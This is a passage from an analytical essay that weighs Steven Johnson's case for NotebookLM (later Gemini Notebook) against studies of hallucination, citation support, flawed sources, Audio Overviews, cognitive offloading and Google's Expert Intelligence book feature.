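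This is a much better test than the essays on Calvino and Eno that had impressed him in 2022, because he knew the right answer and chose a text that was not in the model's training data. A simple search might well have missed the passage, since a description of a ticking suitcase shares few words with a question about suspense. But Johnson told Gemini in the question that something was being withheld, and a ticking suitcase is a familiar sign of a bomb. He also concedes that some of the events in the book would have been in the training data. He printed one of the four answers and judged them all himself. The example shows that a model can connect distant parts of a book, but finding out how often it makes mistakes would take many more questions.

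### Answers that depart from the source

A grounded answer can fail because it departs from the source, its citation doesn't support it, or the source is wrong. Most of the research measures departures from the source.

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos tested NotebookLM on work a reporter might give it. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempted US ban on TikTok, and asked five questions, some broad and some narrow, about sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents. Two of NotebookLM's 15 answers contained at least one hallucination, compared with 10 of 25 for ChatGPT and Gemini combined. One researcher marked all the answers, and the sample is tiny. The 95 per cent confidence interval for NotebookLM's error rate is about 4 to 38 per cent, and chance could account for the gap between the tools.

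The kinds of error are more informative than the rate. The tools made up a few quotations, but mostly they overinterpreted. They presented a senator's opinion about TikTok as fact, or described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in the text indicated this. Chiang's word "blurry" fits these errors quite well, even though the answers were based on supplied documents.

A medical study comes closer to isolating the effect of grounding. Johno, Johno and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing pancreatic cancer staging with large language models*, had radiologists write scan findings for 100 fictional patients. In January 2025 they asked NotebookLM and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model it ran on at the time, to stage each patient's cancer under Japanese guidelines. They counted an answer as correct only if every part was right. NotebookLM, with the guidelines uploaded, staged 70 patients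 correctly. Gemini alone got 35 right without the guidelines and 38 with their text pasted into the prompt, and the difference between those two scores could be chance.

This weakens the claim in Johnson's essay that NotebookLM is reliable because it has the facts in its context window. Gemini had all 4,376 words of the guidelines in its window and did hardly any better than without them. Staging is harder than looking up a fact because the model has to apply several overlapping rules, and NotebookLM seems to have done better because of how it picked out the relevant ones. Its hidden settings may also have helped. It still misclassified 30 patients, and for 22 of them it had retrieved all the rules it needed but misapplied them. In one case it called a tumour borderline operable because of growth into the vein of the spleen, when the correct category was operable. The fictional cases were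 also clearer than real ones, so the researchers regard 70 per cent as an upper bound for that version. Google has since given the product newer models, which probably make fewer such mistakes.

Loading the whole text works better for novels. Du and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,124 questions about 103 novels, after removing any question that one of four leading models could answer from memory. When a novel fitted into the context window, loading all of it beat a single search by 10.9 per cent on average and repeated searches by 4.4 per cent. Most of the models still struggled with texts this long, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did well, which helps Johnson's case because NotebookLM uses Gemini models. The two studies' results probably differ because a plot, like the one with the suitcase and the bomb, runs through a whole book, while a tumour's stage depends on a few paragraphs.

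Models also seem to invent more when given longer inputs. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of made-up facts, so that software could check the models' answers against the database. Some questions were about things that were not in the documents, much like Johnson's request for an essay on the non-existent Antoine De Machelet. Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented an answer 1.19 per cent of the time, and other strong models 5 to 7 per cent. At 128,000 tokens, slightly less than the Houdini notes, the rate nearly tripled. At 200,000 tokens, it was above 10 per cent for all 11 models that could take that much text.

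Roig did not test Gemini, so these are not NotebookLM's error rates. The rates varied widely by model. In one set of runs with the shorter documents, GLM 4.5 invented answers to fewer than 2 per cent of the trap questions and DeepSeek V3 to almost 29 per cent. Some models that were good at finding facts still made up missing ones, so a tool that does well on Johnson's needle-in-a-haystack tests may do badly when the answer is not in the documents.

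Language models can do worse on long inputs even when they find the relevant passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), researchers lengthened problems by inserting unrelated essays between the evidence and the question. Models that could retrieve all the evidence still failed problems they had solved in the short version. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, also fell as the input grew, on tests of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and was lowest when the evidence lay near the middle. Models use their input unevenly even when all of it fits in the context window and they can, as Johnson wrote of long-context models, "see the entire haystack".

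### Citations that do not support the answer

Citations help users catch these errors, and NotebookLM's have a clear advantage over those of a chatbot that answers from its weights. Lin and Cho cite earlier researchers who could confirm the existence of only 71 to 77 per cent of ChatGPT-4's references. NotebookLM cites documents the user has uploaded, so its sources at least exist.

The passage may still not support the sentence. NotebookLM staged 22 patients wrongly despite having the right rules, and in those cases its excerpts contained the information that showed the mistake. A radiologist who read them could find the error, whereas Gemini on its own gave only a stage, with no way to tell where it had gone wrong. A patient would find it much harder to spot the error from the excerpts. Johno and colleagues did not test whether the excerpts save doctors time.

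*Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare* describes more thorough checking than most ordinary users will do. The researchers used NotebookLM to extract details from the studies they were reviewing, and four of them compared the results with the original articles. They found few discrepancies, mostly minor numerical ones, but did not report a rate.

Accuracy can improve while citations get worse. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches for The New York Times to assess AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. The share of correct answers rose from 85 per cent with Gemini 2 to 91 per cent with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that Oumi could not verify from the linked pages also rose, from 37 to 56 per cent. Google says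 the study has "serious holes". AI Overviews draws on the web rather than a user's own files, so the figures don't carry over to NotebookLM.

In 2024, Johnson went further than the launch post had, writing that NotebookLM "will not only give accurate and nuanced information" but also document exactly which passages were relevant to each part of an answer. Testing this claim requires counting how often NotebookLM's citations support the sentences they are attached to, which none of the NotebookLM studies did.

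### Sources that are wrong

If a user uploads a biography full of errors, a faithful answer will repeat them and accurately cite the pages where they appear. Careful authors make such errors too. The policeman at the crime scene is Officer Fitzgerald in Johnson's prompt for the detective game, but what appears to be the same man is Officer Fitzpatrick in his essay.

Lin and Cho also tested NotebookLM with the kind of imperfect sources that students use. They uploaded 16 study guides, totalling 216,117 words, which medical students had written without their teachers' help. NotebookLM answered 74.4 per cent of the dermatology questions correctly with the guides, compared with 66.9 per cent with only the blank page. Much of the gap came from questions it had failed to answer in at least one of three attempts. Without those questions, the blank-page score was 77.8 per cent. The guides helped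 with one group of easier questions, where the score rose from 27 to 34 out of 38. In a harder group it fell from 18 to 15 out of 26, though that could be chance. Lin and Cho suspect that the search failed when a question lacked the keywords needed to find the right page. They did not count the errors in the guides, so it is unclear how many wrong answers those errors caused.

ChatGPT-4o Mini, a small model given no notes, scored 84.3 per cent. A student revising for this exam would have got more right answers from it than from the grounded chatbot, though the two use different models, so the result doesn't show that grounding does harm.

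Johnson's method relies on the user to choose good sources, as he did with his own library in 2005. He ends the essay by saying that what matters most for a mind or a long-context model is "what you put into it". The method suits a historian who can tell a good archive from a poor one and would notice a false statement about his own book. Someone new to a subject is less able to do either, and Google's first public demonstration of Tailwind used class notes as the sources.

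## From Audio Overviews to Gemini Notebook, 2024 to 2026

NotebookLM became widely known in the autumn of 2024 through Audio Overviews, which Google launched that September. The feature turns a user's documents into a conversation between two synthetic hosts, usually about ten minutes long, and gives no citations. In Scientific American's *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?* (2024), Johnson said that another team at Google had developed the audio but had no product to put it in. His own team heard a demonstration and thought that some people would rather hear a summary than read one. He also argued that people remember well what they hear in an engaging conversation.

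### How documents become a conversation

At launch, Gemini 1.5 Pro processed the documents, one of the product's developers told the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Its instructions are to pick out the most interesting things in the sources and explain them with helpful metaphors. Johnson considers these instructions more a writer's achievement than a technical one. In interviews that autumn, he said the model drafts and revises an outline, writes a full script, then criticises the script and rewrites it. A later step adds what he called disfluencies (the pauses, filler words and banter of ordinary talk), and a speech model then reads the script aloud in two voices.

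Johnson says a model can follow an instruction to be interesting because surprise comes from a gap between what people expect and what they get, and a language model constantly calculates what to expect. This can't be the whole explanation, since misprints are also improbable but rarely interesting. He regards metaphor as a kind of translation, in which the model keeps the meaning and changes the form.

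Google hasn't published the full prompt. The programmer Simon Willison posted a transcript in which a user, Jaden Geller, got the hosts to talk about their instructions. The hosts described a long passage about the ideal listener, who values efficiency, and a rule to begin with a clear overview. This description may be accurate, but the model could also have invented plausible instructions.

The feature spread through clips shared online. In one of the most popular clips, a user had the hosts discover that they were AI and wonder whether their memories were made up. By December, Spotify was giving its listeners a similar two-host "podcast" about their own year in music.

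### Errors that are hard to hear

Allison Parshall, the Scientific American reporter, tested the feature on a dense physics paper about nuclear clocks that she had just written about. Understanding it had taken her days and conversations with about four scientists. The hosts oversimplified the paper but were broadly right until about two thirds of the way through, when they spent two minutes on what she called nonsense about "Einstein stuff". She also played Emily Bender an overview of one of Bender's own linguistics papers. The hosts presented its small case study of a Brazilian language as a big experiment, though the paper hadn't framed it that way. Anjana Susarla of Michigan State University was impressed by the overview of her own study. Three trials are too few to give an error rate, but a listener who didn't know the material as these three did would probably have missed both mistakes.

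Johnson replied that anyone who wants the most factual answer should use NotebookLM in text, and that Audio Overviews are "a little bit looser". This is honest, and consistent with his view that people should be able to check a model against its sources. But his argument for trusting NotebookLM then doesn't cover Audio Overviews, the feature that made it famous. Someone listening in a car can't click on a passage to check the source, and the hosts sound the same whether they are discussing the paper or talking nonsense.

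The hosts' disfluencies make this worse. Bender had long argued that people imagine a mind behind fluent text, and a voice that hesitates, laughs and agrees gives them more reason to. She objected that the hosts sound knowledgeable even though nobody is accountable for what they say. Rachel Feltman, who presents the magazine's podcast, recognised the breaths, giggles and vocal fry as habits that listeners send her and other women angry emails about. She thought the developers had taken these habits from existing podcasts. Google told Parshall that its models "can be trained on some YouTube content" under agreements with creators, but wouldn't say which agreements.

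Feltman also heard an overview of her own website. The hosts called her "incredibly adaptable" and praised each of her projects, and she felt that they were talking at each other rather than having a conversation. Johnson's team deliberately made the hosts constantly cheerful because they wanted the overviews to sound like a great radio show. Google later let users change the tone, and Johnson had the hosts mock one of his articles in the style of an insult comic. Customisation can fix the flattery, but a user who wants an accurate account still has to read the original text.

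### The Gold Rush notebook

Johnson claims much more for the written side of the product. In *Revenge Of The Humanities*, published in Adjacent Possible in June 2024, he argued that language models connect human intelligence without replacing it. His example was a notebook with about 300,000 words of interviews from NASA's oral history project. He and the podcaster Dan Shipper used it to plan a documentary about the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. Johnson had meant to show how well NotebookLM could assemble a timeline. Shipper instead asked it for an unexpected scientific connection of the kind Johnson's books are known for. The results astonished Johnson, who gave much of the credit to Shipper's questions.

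Johnson drew on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who calls language models a "cultural technology" that, like writing or print, gives people access to what others know. Gopnik thinks it is a category mistake to treat the models as agents that act in the world. Johnson concluded that a model is less intelligent than a small child in many ways, but already superhuman at summary, translation and association.

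A year later Bill Wasik, Johnson's long-time editor, described in detail how Johnson works in an essay for The New York Times Magazine. Johnson was exploring an idea for a book on the California Gold Rush. He gave NotebookLM passages from H. W. Brands's history *The Age of Gold* and the text of *Discovery of the Yosemite* by Lafayette Bunnell, who belonged to the militia that rode into the Yosemite Valley in 1851. He also added two accounts, from public-domain websites, of the Native people whom the militia expelled. He told the model who he was and asked what these two accounts contained that the other sources lacked.

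NotebookLM answered that one of the sources included short biographies, which made its subjects more human, whereas Brands and Bunnell tended to present a "tribal mass". The names it listed included Maria Lebrado, a granddaughter of the Yosemite chief Teneiya. Johnson asked for more and got nearly 600 words. Lebrado was one of 72 people forced out of the valley in March 1851, and later married a Mexican man who ran a pack train. A white historian "discovered" her in the 1920s. Johnson noticed that she had returned to the valley near the end of her life, and saw that a book could open with that visit and then move back in time, as the film *Titanic* does.

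The software made the comparison and found the name, while Johnson chose the sources and the question, recognised a main character and thought of the structure. In *Machine Readable*, he stressed that he had already read Brands and Bunnell in full, and that the passages from Brands were his own highlights. He used the model's answers about the other two accounts like jacket copy, to decide what was worth reading. He could then look for Lebrado as he read, though he still didn't know whether she would work as a character.

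Relying on highlights also has a weakness that Johnson doesn't mention. NotebookLM had only the parts of *The Age of Gold* that he had marked, so its remark about Brands was based on Johnson's highlighting and not on how the whole book treats individual Native people. Johnson was in a position to see this because he had read the book. A student who hadn't read it might have repeated the remark in an essay, with a citation.

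Other writers object to the method itself. The biographer Stacy Schiff told the magazine that asking AI for structure is "like enlisting someone to eat your hot fudge sundae for you". Johnson largely agreed, since he enjoys working out a structure and considers it one of his strengths. He uses the tool to try out possible structures, such as chapters that start a million years before the Gold Rush and move gradually closer to it, and then judges them himself. He finds current models too supportive and doesn't trust them to judge whether an approach is any good.

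The journalist Ezra Klein has a more fundamental objection. He believes that spending seven hours with a book changes readers because they make their own connections, which a summary can't do for them. Johnson also accepted this, and wrote that it would be "a step backwards" if people mainly used NotebookLM in place of reading core sources. He pointed out that the application keeps the full text of every source available to the user, with citations that lead back to it. These features make it easier to read the original, but they don't show that people do.

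### Offloading and "uploading"

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a calculator. In the first half of 2026, UC Berkeley's law school announced a default ban on using AI to plan, draft or edit work for credit. Johnson responded in *Cognitive Uploading*, published in Adjacent Possible, that such bans are based on the assumption that any use of AI reduces thinking, when it can also give people more to think about. He had coined the title phrase almost as a joke on the podcast Future Around & Find Out.

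For example, Johnson says NotebookLM can write a quiz on a document, explain each wrong answer and link to the relevant passage. When he is drafting an essay, he asks it "what am I missing?" One of his team's first prototypes, Contrarian, produced a counter-argument to the user's paragraph. He also imagines how an ideal student would write a research paper. The student and the AI plan which sources to read, and the AI can search for them. The student then reads all the essential sources, drafts an outline, asks the AI to criticize it, and writes every paragraph, using the AI to check facts and suggest phrasing. His rule is to treat the AI as one would a human tutor or editor.

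Berkeley's policy allows students to use AI to identify sources but forbids them to upload their course readings. Johnson's approach with NotebookLM began the other way around, with users finding the documents and the software helping them understand the material. The school's stated reason is narrower than the assumption Johnson attributes to it. It wants students to learn the skills they need to judge an AI's work before they rely on it.

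Research on offloading gives critics some support. In an experiment at MIT, 54 people wrote essays over four months with ChatGPT, a search engine or no help, while sensors recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed less neural engagement. The paper warned that students who use AI for long essays may skip the work of synthesising information from memory. Newport quotes this passage with concern in *Is AI Making Us Lazy?*. After headlines claimed that ChatGPT makes people stupid, the lead researcher, Nataliya Kosmyna, replied that the findings were preliminary, came from one task and did not show lasting damage, as Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* reports.

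Johnson could fairly say that his ideal student avoids the problem by writing their own essay. A University of Pennsylvania study, described in New Scientist, is harder for him to answer. In it, 1,100 volunteers used either a chatbot or an ordinary web search to research how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote a short essay of advice. They all wrote their own essays, but those who had used the chatbot produced thinner and less original ones. In related experiments, the difference remained when both groups saw the same facts. If these findings are right, finding and combining sources is part of how people learn, and more accurate answers won't make up for skipping it.

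Johnson calls this kind of searching good offloading. He argues that the realistic alternative is often to do nothing. In the late 1990s he spent months on books and library visits before he knew that a link between ants and cities was worth pursuing for *Emergence*. Now he can test a similar hunch in minutes, so he tests more of them and studies the promising ones properly. This is a good argument for an author with more ideas than time, but a weaker one for a student with an assigned topic, who would otherwise have had to do the research.

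Johnson admits that enforcement is the harder problem, and that a ban might make sense if most students would have the AI write the paper. He thinks that view of students is probably too cynical and that better design can steer people towards learning. He may be right, but he offers no trial of his ideal method, and Google employs him to promote and improve the product he recommends for that method.

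### What has become possible, and what Johnson sets aside

Johnson's idea of the adjacent possible now applies to his own work. One example is how easily he can explore hunches, and another is software. In 2024 he wrote that someone like him, who can't program, might one day create a whole application by describing it, but that "we are not there yet". By his 2026 podcast interview, he was discussing custom software for everyone as part of the adjacent possible, a next step that was now available.

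In an interview for Freethink's *Google AI exec*, Johnson granted that models hallucinate and that there are alignment and safety problems, but insisted that "what this is not is hype". He said the one mistake is to dismiss them as stochastic parrots or autocomplete. What models have done since 2022 supports his view of their abilities, but it doesn't show whether any particular product is useful.

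He says much less about employment. His 2024 essay argues that clear writing has become a technical skill and that the humanities are newly valuable to technology companies, and in July 2026 he cited a report on AI companies hiring philosophers. A few such jobs are weak evidence of what will happen to everyone else's. In *Machine Readable* he put aside "the long-term debate about radical job loss and superintelligence" to ask what AI is good for today.

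He did much the same in Adjacent Possible's *Notebooks And The Extended Mind*, where he judged it unlikely that machines are close to sentience. He wrote that a more pressing question is how to build tools that deepen people's understanding, and added that he almost never hears colleagues in his part of Google Labs discuss consciousness. But the danger in his earlier essay on superintelligence didn't depend on machines being conscious, so doubts about sentience don't rule it out. He also once said that technology companies have a duty to run premortems on new products, but these essays don't include one for his own.

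### Software that finds the sources

Wuellner and Bin Shafqat (2026) write in *Do better research with NotebookLM* that the product had been most helpful to people who arrived with their own sources and a good grasp of their project. On 8 June 2026 Google released an update that let users start with a loose idea and have the software find documents through Google Search and add them to the notebook. The update also gave each notebook a cloud computer on which the model could write and run code, so that it could, for example, analyse a sales spreadsheet by calculating the answer instead of predicting it. Customers on Google's most expensive plans received the update first.

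When Google compared the new system's answers with the old one's, the new system won more than 65 per cent of the comparisons on average. It won 69.9 per cent for large documents and 78.2 per cent for web research and finding sources, which users had previously done themselves. These figures measure improvement over the previous version, not how often either version was wrong.

The product became Gemini Notebook on 16 July. Woodward (2026), in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, said that more than 30 million people and 600,000 organisations used it, and that notebooks would also work inside the Gemini app and, later, Google Search. Johnson had suggested the name NotebookLM in May 2023, on the condition that Google could drop the "LM" if the product succeeded. The Next Web's *Google renames NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook and expands code execution* (2026) reported that the product's core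 proposition, answers based exclusively on sources the user provides, was unchanged. That was no longer quite true after the June update, which let the software provide sources too.

### Expert Intelligence

On 27 August Google announced Expert Intelligence, which lets people add books they have bought from Google Play to a notebook. It started with more than 100,000 titles from publishers including Penguin Random House, Macmillan and Bloomsbury. Johnson had wanted something like it for years. His public notebook on creativity held about 30,000 words of his articles but none of the quarter of a million words in his three books on innovation, because including them would have meant giving them away. In *Introducing Expert Intelligence*, Johnson (2026) calls such paid-for knowledge the "intellectual dark matter" that had been unavailable for source grounding. In October Google added hundreds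 of textbooks from OpenStax and S Chand, which Venkatraman (2026) announced in *Gemini Notebook makes hundreds of textbooks available to help students learn*.

Johnson and Houghteling (2026) write in their announcement, *Expert Intelligence*, that a reader must own the book through Google Play Books. If that reader shares the notebook, the book is unavailable to collaborators unless they buy their own copies. They don't say how Google and the publishers divide the money from ebook sales, or whether an author earns anything more when a reader asks hundreds of questions about a book.

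Johnson lists training among the matters that needed new restrictions, but the August announcement doesn't mention it, though Google's general terms for the product do. In *What happens when you send feedback*, Google says it won't use notebook content "to directly train" its foundation models unless the user chooses to give feedback. It won't use content from business and education accounts this way even if the user gives feedback. Data that a notebook shares with other Google services, such as the Gemini app, is covered by those services' own terms, which allow Google to use it for product improvement. Those terms matter more as Google connects notebooks to its other products.

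These promises also don't cover how Google trained Gemini, which publishers and authors sued the company over in July. The Association of American Publishers says Google copied books it had obtained for strictly limited uses, such as Google Books, and took others from pirate sites. According to Search Engine Journal, Google argued in a policy paper on 25 June that training on public web data is fair use, but the publishers' claim also concerns books they had supplied under agreements. If the publishers are right, a reader may pay for a book to question it through a model already trained on unlicensed copies of books.

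Better sources remove one weakness of Johnson's method, because an edited book is usually a safer basis for an answer than a student's lecture notes. But a model can have the right text and still misapply it, as in the pancreatic cancer study. One of Google's examples is a woman who uploads her journal alongside a doctor's book on menopause to see how its advice applies to her. Citations to the book would show her what the doctor wrote, but not whether it fits her case.

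### What remains of the user's choice

Google responds to worries about automatic source-finding by saying that users are "still in control of the sources" they add. They can reject a suggestion, remove a document or open it and read it. They have less control in public notebooks, where readers can switch the curator's sources on and off but can't add their own, according to Google's *Use public notebooks and featured notebooks in Gemini Notebook*. This can work well when the curator is an expert, but the reader is then trusting the expert's selection.

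Johnson's original case for selection assumed that the person choosing the sources had read them, as he had read the passages he kept in his 2005 library. By the time of the Gold Rush notebook, he was asking questions about two accounts he had not yet read, though he knew the other two books well. Someone who starts with a loose idea and accepts what Google Search finds may know none of the sources. Google then supplies the search, the model and, increasingly, the books.

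Johnson explained the product's name with a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. A man named Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook in place of his memory. He reads in it that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, believes it, and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. But Otto wrote down the address himself when he learned it. When a user accepts sources found by software, other people wrote what is in the notebook, and the user can rely on it as Otto does only after reading it.
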